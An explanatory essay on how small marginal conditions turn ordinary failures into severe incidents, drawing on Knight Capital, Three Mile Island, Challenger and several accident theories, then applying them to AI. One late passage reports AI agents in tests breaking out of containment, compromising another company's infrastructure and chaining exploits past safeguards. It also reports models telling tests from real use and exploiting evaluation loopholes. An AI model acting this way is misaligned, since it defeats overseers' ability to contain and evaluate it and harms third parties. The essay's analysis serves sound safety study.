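# Why marginal conditions sometimes produce severe AI incidents

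## The question and the terms it needs

A severe AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to grave harm, such as deaths, a ruinous financial loss or the failure of a power grid. People who investigate severe accidents, whether or not AI is involved, often trace them back to something small, such as an untested setting or a message that nobody read. The same circumstance usually does no damage. A *marginal condition* is a small, local or rare circumstance that is harmless on its own but makes the difference between an ordinary failure and a severe one. It is open to dispute how often marginal conditions decide the outcome, and whether anyone assessing the system beforehand could have known that they would.

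One case, told in full, supplies most of the vocabulary. It has no AI in it.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

In 2012 Knight Capital Americas, a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for its customers and for itself), handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the fullest account of what happened.

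The fault was in SMARS, an order-routing program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop the router once the child orders had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier place in the code and did not retest Power Peg. The counter could no longer stop the router when Power Peg was running, but this had no effect for seven years because nobody used the feature.

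Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for retail orders, to open on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote code for it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight's staff installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and no one noticed the mistake.

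When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

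From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the open, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the open, senior people saw a huge position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The engineers then tried a natural repair and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still had Power Peg, so more orders triggered it and the losses grew faster.

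SMARS was ordinary automation that followed fixed instructions throughout and did not learn. The incident makes a good first case because it is thoroughly documented and because explaining it doesn't require any disputed ideas about machine intelligence.

### Naming the parts

The *trigger* is the event that starts a particular incident. At Knight, it was the arrival of flagged orders at the eighth server. A *standing condition*, which safety researchers also call a latent condition, is a weakness that existed long before the incident. Knight had several, including the dead code, the displaced counter and a limit that had no effect. The eighth server had been missed only days earlier. That oversight is the clearest marginal condition in the story, because it affected one machine in eight and did no harm until a flagged order reached it.

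An *amplifier* turns a local fault into a large loss, through speed, scale or wide permissions. At Knight, the amplifier was speed. In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman put the cost at $10 million a minute and regarded such disruptions as a natural consequence of how share trading had changed over the previous decade. Speed also produced *tight coupling*, meaning that a fault in one part reaches others too quickly for anyone to step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a well-known theory of accidents partly on this idea. People at Knight watched and worked on the problem throughout, but they could not diagnose it as fast as the router could trade.

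Knight had safeguards against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed orders internally. All of them were upstream of SMARS, so a fault inside SMARS bypassed them all. The fault's position was therefore a *common cause*, a single circumstance that defeats several safeguards at once, so that their failures are not independent. Anyone who had counted those controls as separate layers would have badly overestimated the protection.

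Industries use different terms for events of different severity, and sometimes use the same term differently. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* could plausibly lead to an incident, and a *near miss* is an event that almost caused harm. In aviation, as the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains, a small cockpit fire is an "incident" if the crew puts it out quickly and an "accident" if it burns someone. Under the OECD's definitions, only the fire that burns someone would be an incident, and the one put out quickly would be a near miss. The choice of definition affects which events are recorded, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose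 AI* (2025) accordingly treats the level of risk materialisation as one of seven dimensions of a reporting system.

By these definitions, Power Peg was a hazard from 2005 onwards, and the early orders that set off the e-mails but no runaway trading were a near miss. Knight had also had a smaller, related incident in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday and automatically quoted prices from it, at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders unchecked. The 2011 incident was a *precursor*, an event that completes part of the path to a severe incident and stops short of it. The same control was missing in August 2012, although the trigger was unrelated.

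A *base rate* is how often an event has occurred per unit of exposure, and forecasters use it as a starting point. For Knight, the unit might be a trading day or a software release. For AI, the unit is harder to choose and measure. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. They point out that a raw count of incidents combines people's readiness to report, the amount of AI in use and the harm done per use. They roughly estimate that conversations in which Americans raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with harmful replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of harmful replies therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, even though their number increased.

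### Fault trees and event trees

In a *system-level risk assessment*, engineers list the ways a whole system could fail and estimate how likely and how bad each failure would be. They do this before anything has gone wrong, usually by drawing one or both of two diagrams.

A fault tree traces a disaster back to its possible causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tells the analyst to pick one undesired "top event", ask what could cause it, then ask what could cause each of those causes, and so on. Gates show how the causes combine. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, while an AND gate needs all of them. For Knight, the top event might be "the router sends orders without stopping". It would sit above an AND gate with three inputs: old code on at least one server, incoming orders that carry the old flag, and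 a counter that no longer works.

An event tree runs forwards from one initiating event, such as the missed server, and forks at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works. In that example, the forks are whether a second technician checks the installation, whether someone acts on the e-mails, and whether a limit halts the orders. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path, each conditional on what has already happened, to get the chance of reaching its end.

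These methods spread largely after disasters. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry turned to probabilistic assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. An early calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success had put NASA off the approach, and the agency returned to it only after losing the Challenger shuttle in 1986.

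Vesely and colleagues acknowledged that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst finds credible, down to a chosen level of detail. They thought it "simply impossible" to identify every hazard in a complex system, singly and in combination. In their example, a part fails with probability 1 in 1,000, and the designer adds a second, independent one as a backup, so the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But if the analyst left out another way the system could fail because its chance was only 1 in 10,000, the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the calculation suggests. Vesely and colleagues took a calculated failure probability like 10⁻¹⁶ to mean that the system will fail in some way that nobody considered.

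Knight's own review did not reach these difficulties. Before the SEC's market access rule took effect in 2011, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but the reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the penalty, its enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must consider this for each component of each system. Nobody drew a fault tree for the router, so Knight is poor evidence about what a careful one would have missed.

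### Three claims that come apart

The idea that small coincidences cause severe incidents combines three claims, and people who accept one tend to assume the others.

The coincidence claim is that severe incidents need several conditions to occur together. The foresight claim is that assessors cannot foresee the combination. The tail claim is that a few incidents account for most of the harm. Each claim can be true without the others. A single fault in a product with a billion users could do immense damage without any coincidence, and a coincidence of familiar faults may be easy to foresee.

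The coincidence claim can be tested by asking whether the harm would still have been severe if one condition were removed. If the answer is yes in case after case, the claim is false. The claim passes this test fairly well in the Knight case. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for the e-mails could have averted the loss, and that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Yet a firm-wide limit on orders would have contained almost any fault in the router, whatever its cause. The coincidence explains why Knight failed that morning, but the missing limit and the router's speed better explain the size of the loss.

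The claim would also be much weaker if uneventful days had just as many lapses as days with accidents. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that departures from procedure may be about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, but counting lapses in accident reports alone cannot settle this.

The foresight claim needs two distinctions. An event is *unforeseen* if nobody wrote it down beforehand, and *unforeseeable* if nobody could have. Foreseeing a class of failure is also different from foreseeing one instance of it. No one predicted that Power Peg would start up on the eighth server, but more than twenty months earlier, in November 2010, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) had described the class in some detail. It gave the example of a faulty algorithm placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If two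 minutes passed before anyone noticed, the algorithm would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC added that trading errors happened "with some regularity", and it required brokers to install automatic controls that would block such orders before they reached the market.

People disagree about how much credit that deserves. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw objected that the SEC's rule asks for "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls, words whose meaning people settle only after something has gone wrong. A reader replied that years before the accident, the SEC had prescribed the controls Knight lacked. The reader's argument is stronger here. Allspaw is right that firms would choose different limits, but Knight had no automatic firm-wide limit of any size. Its specific failure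 was not foreseen, but that type of failure had been, and guarding against the type could have prevented it.

So the evidence against the foresight claim is a document, dated before the event, that names the combination or its class closely enough for someone to act on it. A thorough assessment that missed the class would support the claim. In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2012) makes a related distinction between uncertainty that comes from chance and uncertainty that comes from ignorance. In Claims Journal's (2012) summary, a perfect storm is a set of rare but known events that happen to occur together, while a black swan lies beyond what anyone understands about the phenomenon. Knight was a perfect storm, in which stale code, a botched installation and unread mail coincided. Paté-Cornell complains that industry and government use both terms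 as excuses to wait for an accident before acting, though she grants that no risk calculation can predict the accident itself.

The tail claim is statistical. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very large outcomes are common enough to make up much of the total. The *tail exponent*, usually written α, measures how fast the chance of an outcome falls as its size grows. For large x, the probability of a loss greater than x is roughly proportional to x^(−α). A loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely when α is 1 and a hundredth as likely when α is 2, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Knight's August loss was about sixty times its October one, which is suggestive, but two losses at one firm are too few to establish a distribution. A long record would refute the claim if the largest few incidents made up a small share of the total harm and continued to do so as the record grew.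 A short record proves little either way, because the worst event may not have happened yet.

### How hindsight distorts the evidence

Nearly everything known about severe incidents comes from people who already knew how they ended, and this bends the evidence in two opposite directions.

Hindsight makes the accident look obvious. NYU's *Fighting Hindsight Bias in White-Collar Investigations* describes mock-jury studies in which only half the participants learn the outcome. Those who know it consistently rate it as more likely and the defendant as more to blame, and the effect is stronger when the outcome is worse. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the psychology, adds that people fix on a single causal story and grow too sure of it. That story is often about a person. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim found that many participants who first completed an "if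 only" thought about an accident then chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. At Knight, that would mean retraining the technician and leaving the router without a limit.

Hindsight also makes the Knight accident look like a fluke, because any story becomes improbable once it has enough detail. The combination of the eighth server, the recycled flag and the counter that somebody moved in 2005 seems too unlikely to happen again. But the probability of another accident is the combined probability of every route to a runaway router, including routes nobody has described yet.

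The SEC's order is open to the same distortion. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, and the blog Kitchen Soap warned engineers against reading a list of broken rules as an explanation of why sensible people acted as they did. The safety researcher Richard Cook commented there that experiments show people's judgments stay biased even after a warning, so a fully objective account is impossible. The review of hindsight bias reports that considering other causal explanations reduces the bias. Documents from before the event help more, and the 2010 rule is strong evidence because knowledge of the outcome cannot have influenced it.

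Judging how much a warning sign meant requires comparing it with what happens on ordinary days. *Assessing and Managing Emerging Risks* (Barrager and North, 2010) quotes the US National Academy of Engineering's observation that missed signals are commonly found after catastrophes. They would also be found after uneventful weeks if anyone looked. How much warning the 97 e-mails gave depends on how often Knight's staff received similar messages on mornings when nothing went wrong. Allspaw asked whether the system had ever sent them before, but the public record doesn't show whether it had.

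## What theories of accidents say about small causes

Most accident researchers accept that a severe accident usually needs several conditions at once. Since the 1970s, they have argued largely about whether anyone can spot small causes, like the server that Knight's technician missed, before an accident happens. Their evidence comes mainly from disasters in nuclear power, chemicals, transport and spaceflight.

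### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

Charles Perrow based his theory of accidents on the one at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a reactor there lost much of its cooling water, and over half of its core melted.

In the reactor, one circuit of water cooled the core and passed the heat to a second circuit, which made steam for the turbine. According to Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the trouble probably began in the second circuit, where a faulty check valve let water into the equipment that purified the supply. The flow to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves shut after a routine test. The steam generators, a Babcock & Wilcox design, could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 for rival designs. Pressure rose around the core, and a relief valve opened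 to release it, as it should have, but then stuck open and let coolant escape.

An indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed, but it registered only that the valve had received a signal to close. The valve had also been leaking for weeks, so readings from its drain pipe had become a poor guide to whether it was open. An emergency system began pumping water into the core. No instrument measured the water level there, so the operators watched the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the circuit, and saw its level rising. They had been trained to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, which could damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency water just as the core was running short of it. So many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. About two hours into the accident, someone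 who had just arrived worked out what was wrong.

In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own.

Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. One was *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. Typical signs are parts that sit close together or share a supply, feedback loops, and indirect measurements. The other was *tight coupling*. At Knight this came from speed, but Perrow also included processes that must run in a fixed order and have little slack. A system can have either property alone. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can usually see why it fails. A university is complex, but it is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute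 for an absent teacher. In a system with both properties, Perrow argued, small failures will sooner or later combine, defeat the safeguards and spread before anyone understands them. He called this a "normal" or "system" accident because it is inherent in the system, even if it rarely happens.

He thought nobody could have foreseen the accident, but he was willing to forecast how often such events would happen. He counted at least sixteen earlier accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power and expected about sixteen more in the next five years.

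Perrow later argued that coincidence also affects whether an accident becomes a catastrophe. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by his figures. He did not consider it a normal accident, because the company had made large, avoidable mistakes. But hundreds of plants capable of a similar disaster had existed for decades, and only Bhopal had had one. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. Perrow concluded that a catastrophe also requires a large volume of gas, wind in the wrong direction, people living nearby who get no warning, and a poor emergency response. The explosion that wrecked the Flixborough chemical works in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few workers were there.

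This is good support for the coincidence claim, and it doesn't depend on complexity or coupling. Circumstances outside the plant, such as the wind and how close people lived, determined whether a bad leak became a disaster, and none of them was hard to foresee.

### Accidents that build up slowly

Perrow looked at how people had built a system. Other researchers looked at how it changed in the years before an accident.

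The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters have an incubation period, during which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard pile up unnoticed or misunderstood. In his view, the information needed to foresee the accident usually exists but doesn't fit what the organisation takes for granted. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "failures of foresight" to him.

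The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known account of how standing conditions combine with a trigger to cause an accident. Each safeguard is a slice and each weakness is a hole. The holes open, close and move over time, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. The model predicts that this will happen eventually, but not when. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, cite an objection from Shrivastava and colleagues that "eventually" may be far longer than anyone intends to run the system. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They consider the model outdated because it treats failures as random. In a real organisation, a single budget cut can open holes in several slices at once.

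Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, explained why weaknesses tend to grow. Managers press for lower costs, and staff look for easier ways to work. Each adjustment makes sense to the person making it, but together they push the work towards the boundary of what is safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reproduces his analysis of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Separate groups made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, and none of them knew how its choices affected the others. Nobody was responsible for looking at all those decisions together, though someone who did might have foreseen the danger.

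The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. For years, engineers had recorded erosion in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each shuttle that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing terrible follows. By January 1986 the burden of proof had shifted, and people who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe. On the night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the boosters, argued that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe.

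Some engineers had foreseen the Challenger accident, including which part would fail and in what weather. Kroll and colleagues generalise from cases like it, arguing that people knew the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act on them, so these were not freak accidents. This is right for Challenger, but the general claim needs more evidence because it relies on disasters that investigators have searched thoroughly for ignored warnings. Barkett and colleagues, who also use Challenger, admit that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. If it is that common, finding it in an organisation does little to predict an accident.

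### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can happen without anything failing first, although all of these accounts can give the impression that something must. In her example with Dulac and Marais, the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs as it approached the planet, and the movement produced a brief false signal in the sensors. The software registered this signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other.

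Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP, an accident happens when nobody enforces the limits that keep the parts of a system, including its managers and regulators, from interacting dangerously. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) groups Reason's model with the old image of falling dominoes because both describe a chain of failures. An engineer who sees accidents as chains of failures will make the parts more reliable or add backups, neither of which would have saved the lander.

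Dulac, Marais and Leveson accept that engineers usually can't predict every route to an accident in a complex system, but they argue that engineers can still rule out whole classes of accident. A shipbuilder can fit lifeboats without predicting every cause of a sinking. In their view, Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated backups as the only remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or fit an interlock. The firm-wide limit that Knight lacked would have been a safeguard of this kind.

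*The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) also describes accidents as products of the whole system, but it questions the assumption that harm is foreseeable at all.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few accidents. In the 1980s and 1990s a group of American researchers, among them Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Karl Weick, set out to learn how. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and their conclusions became known as high-reliability theory.

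On an aircraft carrier, the most junior sailor can call off a landing. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops landing planes. Leaders give safety and performance equal weight, crews rehearse emergencies repeatedly, and anyone who notices a problem is responsible for it until someone solves it or takes it over. Kroll and colleagues add that such organisations treat small irregularities as needing attention. People should therefore notice and fix a marginal condition before a trigger occurs, even if nobody predicted how the two would combine.

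Perrow argued that unexpected failures require local decisions, because only people on the spot can make sense of them, while tightly coupled processes require central control, because there is no time to consult. He doubted that an organisation could have both. The high-reliability researchers thought it could if its people shared training and values, because they would then make similar decisions even when acting separately.

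Dulac, Marais and Leveson object that these organisations are the wrong test. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather, and La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that the crews had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly before engineers had fully resolved a potential problem. Dulac, Marais and Leveson also criticise Roberts's definition of a highly reliable organisation because hardly any organisation still operating would fail to meet it. The definition requires only that the organisation could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't.

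The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal, whose operators had every reason to be careful. According to Perrow, he found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective. Groups inside the military protected their own interests, so people learned the wrong lessons or none. Sagan also argued that backups can do more harm than good. Dulac and colleagues describe an example at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

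Sagan's evidence suits the question better than the carrier studies do, but does not settle it. The arsenal had many near misses but no accidental nuclear explosion, and safeguards or luck could explain that record.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile high-reliability theory with normal accident theory by considering how organisations change over time. In this account, a careful organisation resists drift for years, and high-reliability theory describes it well during that period. But local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. When an emergency then requires everyone to coordinate closely, they can't, and a normal accident follows. The sequence is plausible, but it lets supporters of high-reliability theory dismiss any counterexample by saying that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable.

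### Were the warnings clear?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, known for his case studies of industrial accidents, disputed Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argued that it was not, and that bad management, especially bad communication, explained the accident as well as it explained most other disasters.

Perrow's own account contains much of the evidence. The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor in September 1977, eighteen months earlier, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency water. But the plant was running at only about 9% of its capacity, a lucky marginal condition, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged.

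An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox named Kelley investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with the same equipment. His superiors took up the proposal and sent it to the customer service division, where a manager named Karrasch said he had given it to two subordinates. Neither remembered seeing it. Eventually a colleague met Karrasch at the water cooler and asked about it. Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the colleague unsure which problem he meant. Separately, an engineer named Michelson at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had described almost the entire sequence in a report, including the misleading rise in the pressuriser and the operators' mistaken response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the report in November 1977. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied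 nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters.

Perrow knew all this and still thought the accident was unforeseeable. He argued that the warnings stand out only because everyone knows what happened next. Utilities sent the commission about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and it had no good way to analyse them. Karrasch had more urgent work, much of it arising from new safety rules. An operator who remembered the memo would still have had to recognise which kind of leak was under way, and at Three Mile Island even the experts took too long to do so. Some of the company's engineers also feared that keeping the emergency water on would overfill the pressuriser. After the accident the company sent out the new instruction, but several months later it proved dangerous at another plant, and the company moved back towards the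 old one.

Hopkins is more convincing than Perrow on whether the accident could have been foreseen. Before it happened, Michelson and Kelley each wrote documents that described the combination closely enough for someone to act. The number of other reports explains why nobody did, but it does not make the accident unforeseeable. Perrow's case is stronger on prevention, because engineers disagreed about the right response and the obvious fix was itself dangerous. As with Knight's e-mails, it is unclear how many equally alarming memos were not followed by an accident.

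### When the engineering knowledge is wrong

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, defends the idea of unavoidable accidents on different grounds. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. Downer argues that such a failure need not reveal an error that someone could in principle have caught, contrary to the common view. Engineers rely on tests and models that rest on assumptions about how materials and machines behave, and these assumptions can be wrong even when they are reasonable and well supported. He calls an accident that results from such an assumption an "epistemic accident".

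One mistaken belief about one part could be enough to cause an epistemic accident, so several small failures need not coincide. Downer's argument therefore supports the foresight claim but does not support the coincidence claim. If he is right, such accidents should also be more common where the technology is new and people have little experience with it.

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the point to reactors, deep-sea drilling and other technologies that must almost never fail. He argues that tests and models alone cannot establish that level of reliability, yet civil aviation has achieved it. This suggests that undetectable errors need not make accidents common, and that an industry can be highly reliable without being able to prove it beforehand.

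### Can anyone refute normal accident theory?

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complained that Perrow's concepts are so badly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. In his encyclopedia entry, for example, Perrow lists air traffic control as part of an air transport system that is complex and tightly coupled, but adds a few sentences later that new rules have loosened it somewhat. Dulac and colleagues consider it loosely coupled. Its good safety record counts against Perrow's theory if it is complex and tightly coupled, but supports the theory if it is loosely coupled.

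Accidents are hard to classify under Perrow's theory of system accidents. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, wrote that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. Perrow himself wrote that Chernobyl, Challenger, Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not truly system accidents, because people had made large mistakes in all of them. In the purest system accident, he says, nobody does anything seriously wrong. But investigators nearly always find that somebody did. If each such finding excludes an accident from the theory, the theory can never be wrong about the accidents that remain, and there may be very few of them.

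The claim that an accident is inevitable is also hard to test, because supporters can always answer that it hasn't happened yet. Perrow once had a chance to see how tightly coupled the world was. At the start of 2000, many computers mishandled the date, and some people feared that failures would cascade from one system to the next. The many failures stayed isolated. Perrow gave much of the credit to repairs made beforehand, but also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. This response was fair-minded, but it meant that people had learned how strong the coupling was by waiting to see what happened.

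A weaker version of the theory predicts that plants with more complexity and coupling will have more accidents than similar plants with less of both. Researchers could test this by rating plants without knowing their accident records, then comparing the ratings with the records. Perrow says that 1999 work by Wolf and Berniker, which measured both properties in the petroleum industry, supports his theory. That is encouraging, but the work covers only one industry and this account of it is Perrow's own. A proper comparison would also include plants that had the same conditions but no accident, which Perrow complained nobody investigates.

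### Applying the theories to AI

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, applied Perrow's theory to AI in his 2018 paper *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*. Bianchi and colleagues cite him among those who warn that testing gets neglected in a race to deploy first.

Williams and Yampolskiy drew on both Perrow and his high-reliability critics. They recommended studying the system around an AI component before it fails, instead of looking for a root cause afterwards. One of their examples is the adaptive controllers that engineers began to use in the 1970s and 1980s. These controllers keep adjusting their own model of the machine they control. The marginal condition was a long period of smooth running, which could give a controller too little information to keep its model accurate. The model then gradually drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied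 the missing information, and the controller settled down again. Its designers could not have predicted this, because it happened only when the controller was running a real plant.

Bianchi and colleagues placed the AI of the time on Perrow's chart as complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few systems connected one model to another. They expected the coupling to tighten and proposed simple ways to loosen it, such as a screen where the user must confirm an action. They also added two properties: AI is widely available, so failures can start anywhere, and it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

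Their judgment about coupling quickly became outdated. AI agents now act directly on other systems. Barkett and colleagues cite agents that broke out of containment and compromised another company's infrastructure during tests OpenAI reported in 2026. Many products are also connected less visibly because they depend on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to different uses. In accident theory, this shared model is a common cause. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that a weakness to one type of attack can therefore spread across many domains.

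Reliability can become a standing condition for an accident. *The Missing Variable* (2025) gives the example of a highly reliable AI system whose poorly trained operators stop paying attention. As the system fails less often, they get less practice at noticing failures.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* takes normal accident theory to imply that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems such as general-purpose AI. Its argument for reporting incidents after release is sensible, but the premise is too broad, because Perrow's theory applies only to systems that are tightly coupled as well as complex. A chatbot whose user can read an answer and ignore it is closer to a university, which Perrow classed as complex but loosely coupled, while an agent with permission to delete files or move money is closer to a nuclear reactor, which he classed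 as both complex and tightly coupled. Whether the theory applies therefore depends on a model's permissions and users as well as the model itself, and the same model may be tightly coupled in one deployment and loosely coupled in another.

Leveson's approach is easier to apply to AI because it does not require a broken part. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that estimated how sick patients were from how much their care had cost. Black patients in the United States incur lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this problem. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a good score on a benchmark, a standard test of a model, describes a component and cannot establish that the system using it is safe. This was a serious failure of foresight, but it involved no unlucky coincidence,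 since the flaw did harm every day.

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's theory to the companies that build the most capable models. They point to commercial pressure, uneventful releases that make the next release easier to approve, safety findings that may not reach the people who decide, and companies that largely check themselves. They admit that the same facts would also fit an organisation that is learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose tracking how companies revise their safety policies. If revisions follow new safety information, the companies are learning, and if they follow competitors' moves, standards are drifting. Nobody has yet done this systematically, so the diagnosis is still a hypothesis. The comparison with NASA is also imperfect, because an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's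 odd behaviour is an anomaly at all.

The older theories fit AI least well where a model responds to the safeguards themselves, since a mechanical part such as a valve does not behave differently when inspected. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Downer worried that a test might rest on a false assumption about the world, but with AI the test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

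Reason's model has a similar difficulty because it assumes that holes in the safeguards line up by chance. The agents in the 2026 tests chained several exploits together, which means they looked for one gap after another. Safeguards that would rarely all fail by chance may do so much more often against a system that searches for their weaknesses, and an estimate that treats those failures as random and independent will be too low.

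## Mathematical models of how small conditions cause large losses

An estimate that treats failures as independent can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Mathematical models show how this happens, what has to be true for a small condition to cause a large loss, and what each kind of failure should look like in incident records. They can't show that AI systems fail in a particular way, because the modeller chooses the input values.

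### Conditions that coincide

Suppose a product does severe harm only when five conditions are present together, and each is present in 1 use out of 20. If they are independent, the chance of all five is

(1/20)⁵ = 1/3,200,000.

If a failure occurs in about three of every 10 million uses of a product, a tester who tries the product 10,000 times has about a 0.3% chance of seeing it. Once customers use the product 10 million times a day, the failure happens about three times a day.

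Now add a common cause, such as a bad software update, that is present 1% of the time. While it is present, each condition becomes 50% likely. The chance of all five is then

0.01 × (1/2)⁵ + 0.99 × (1/20)⁵ ≈ 1/3,200.

The five conditions now coincide about 3,100 times a day, roughly 1,000 times as often as before. Yet each condition is present in 5.45% of uses instead of 5%, so someone who measured them separately would hardly notice the difference. About 99.9% of the harm occurs during the 1% of the time when the common cause is present, so an engineer who finds and removes that cause prevents nearly every incident.

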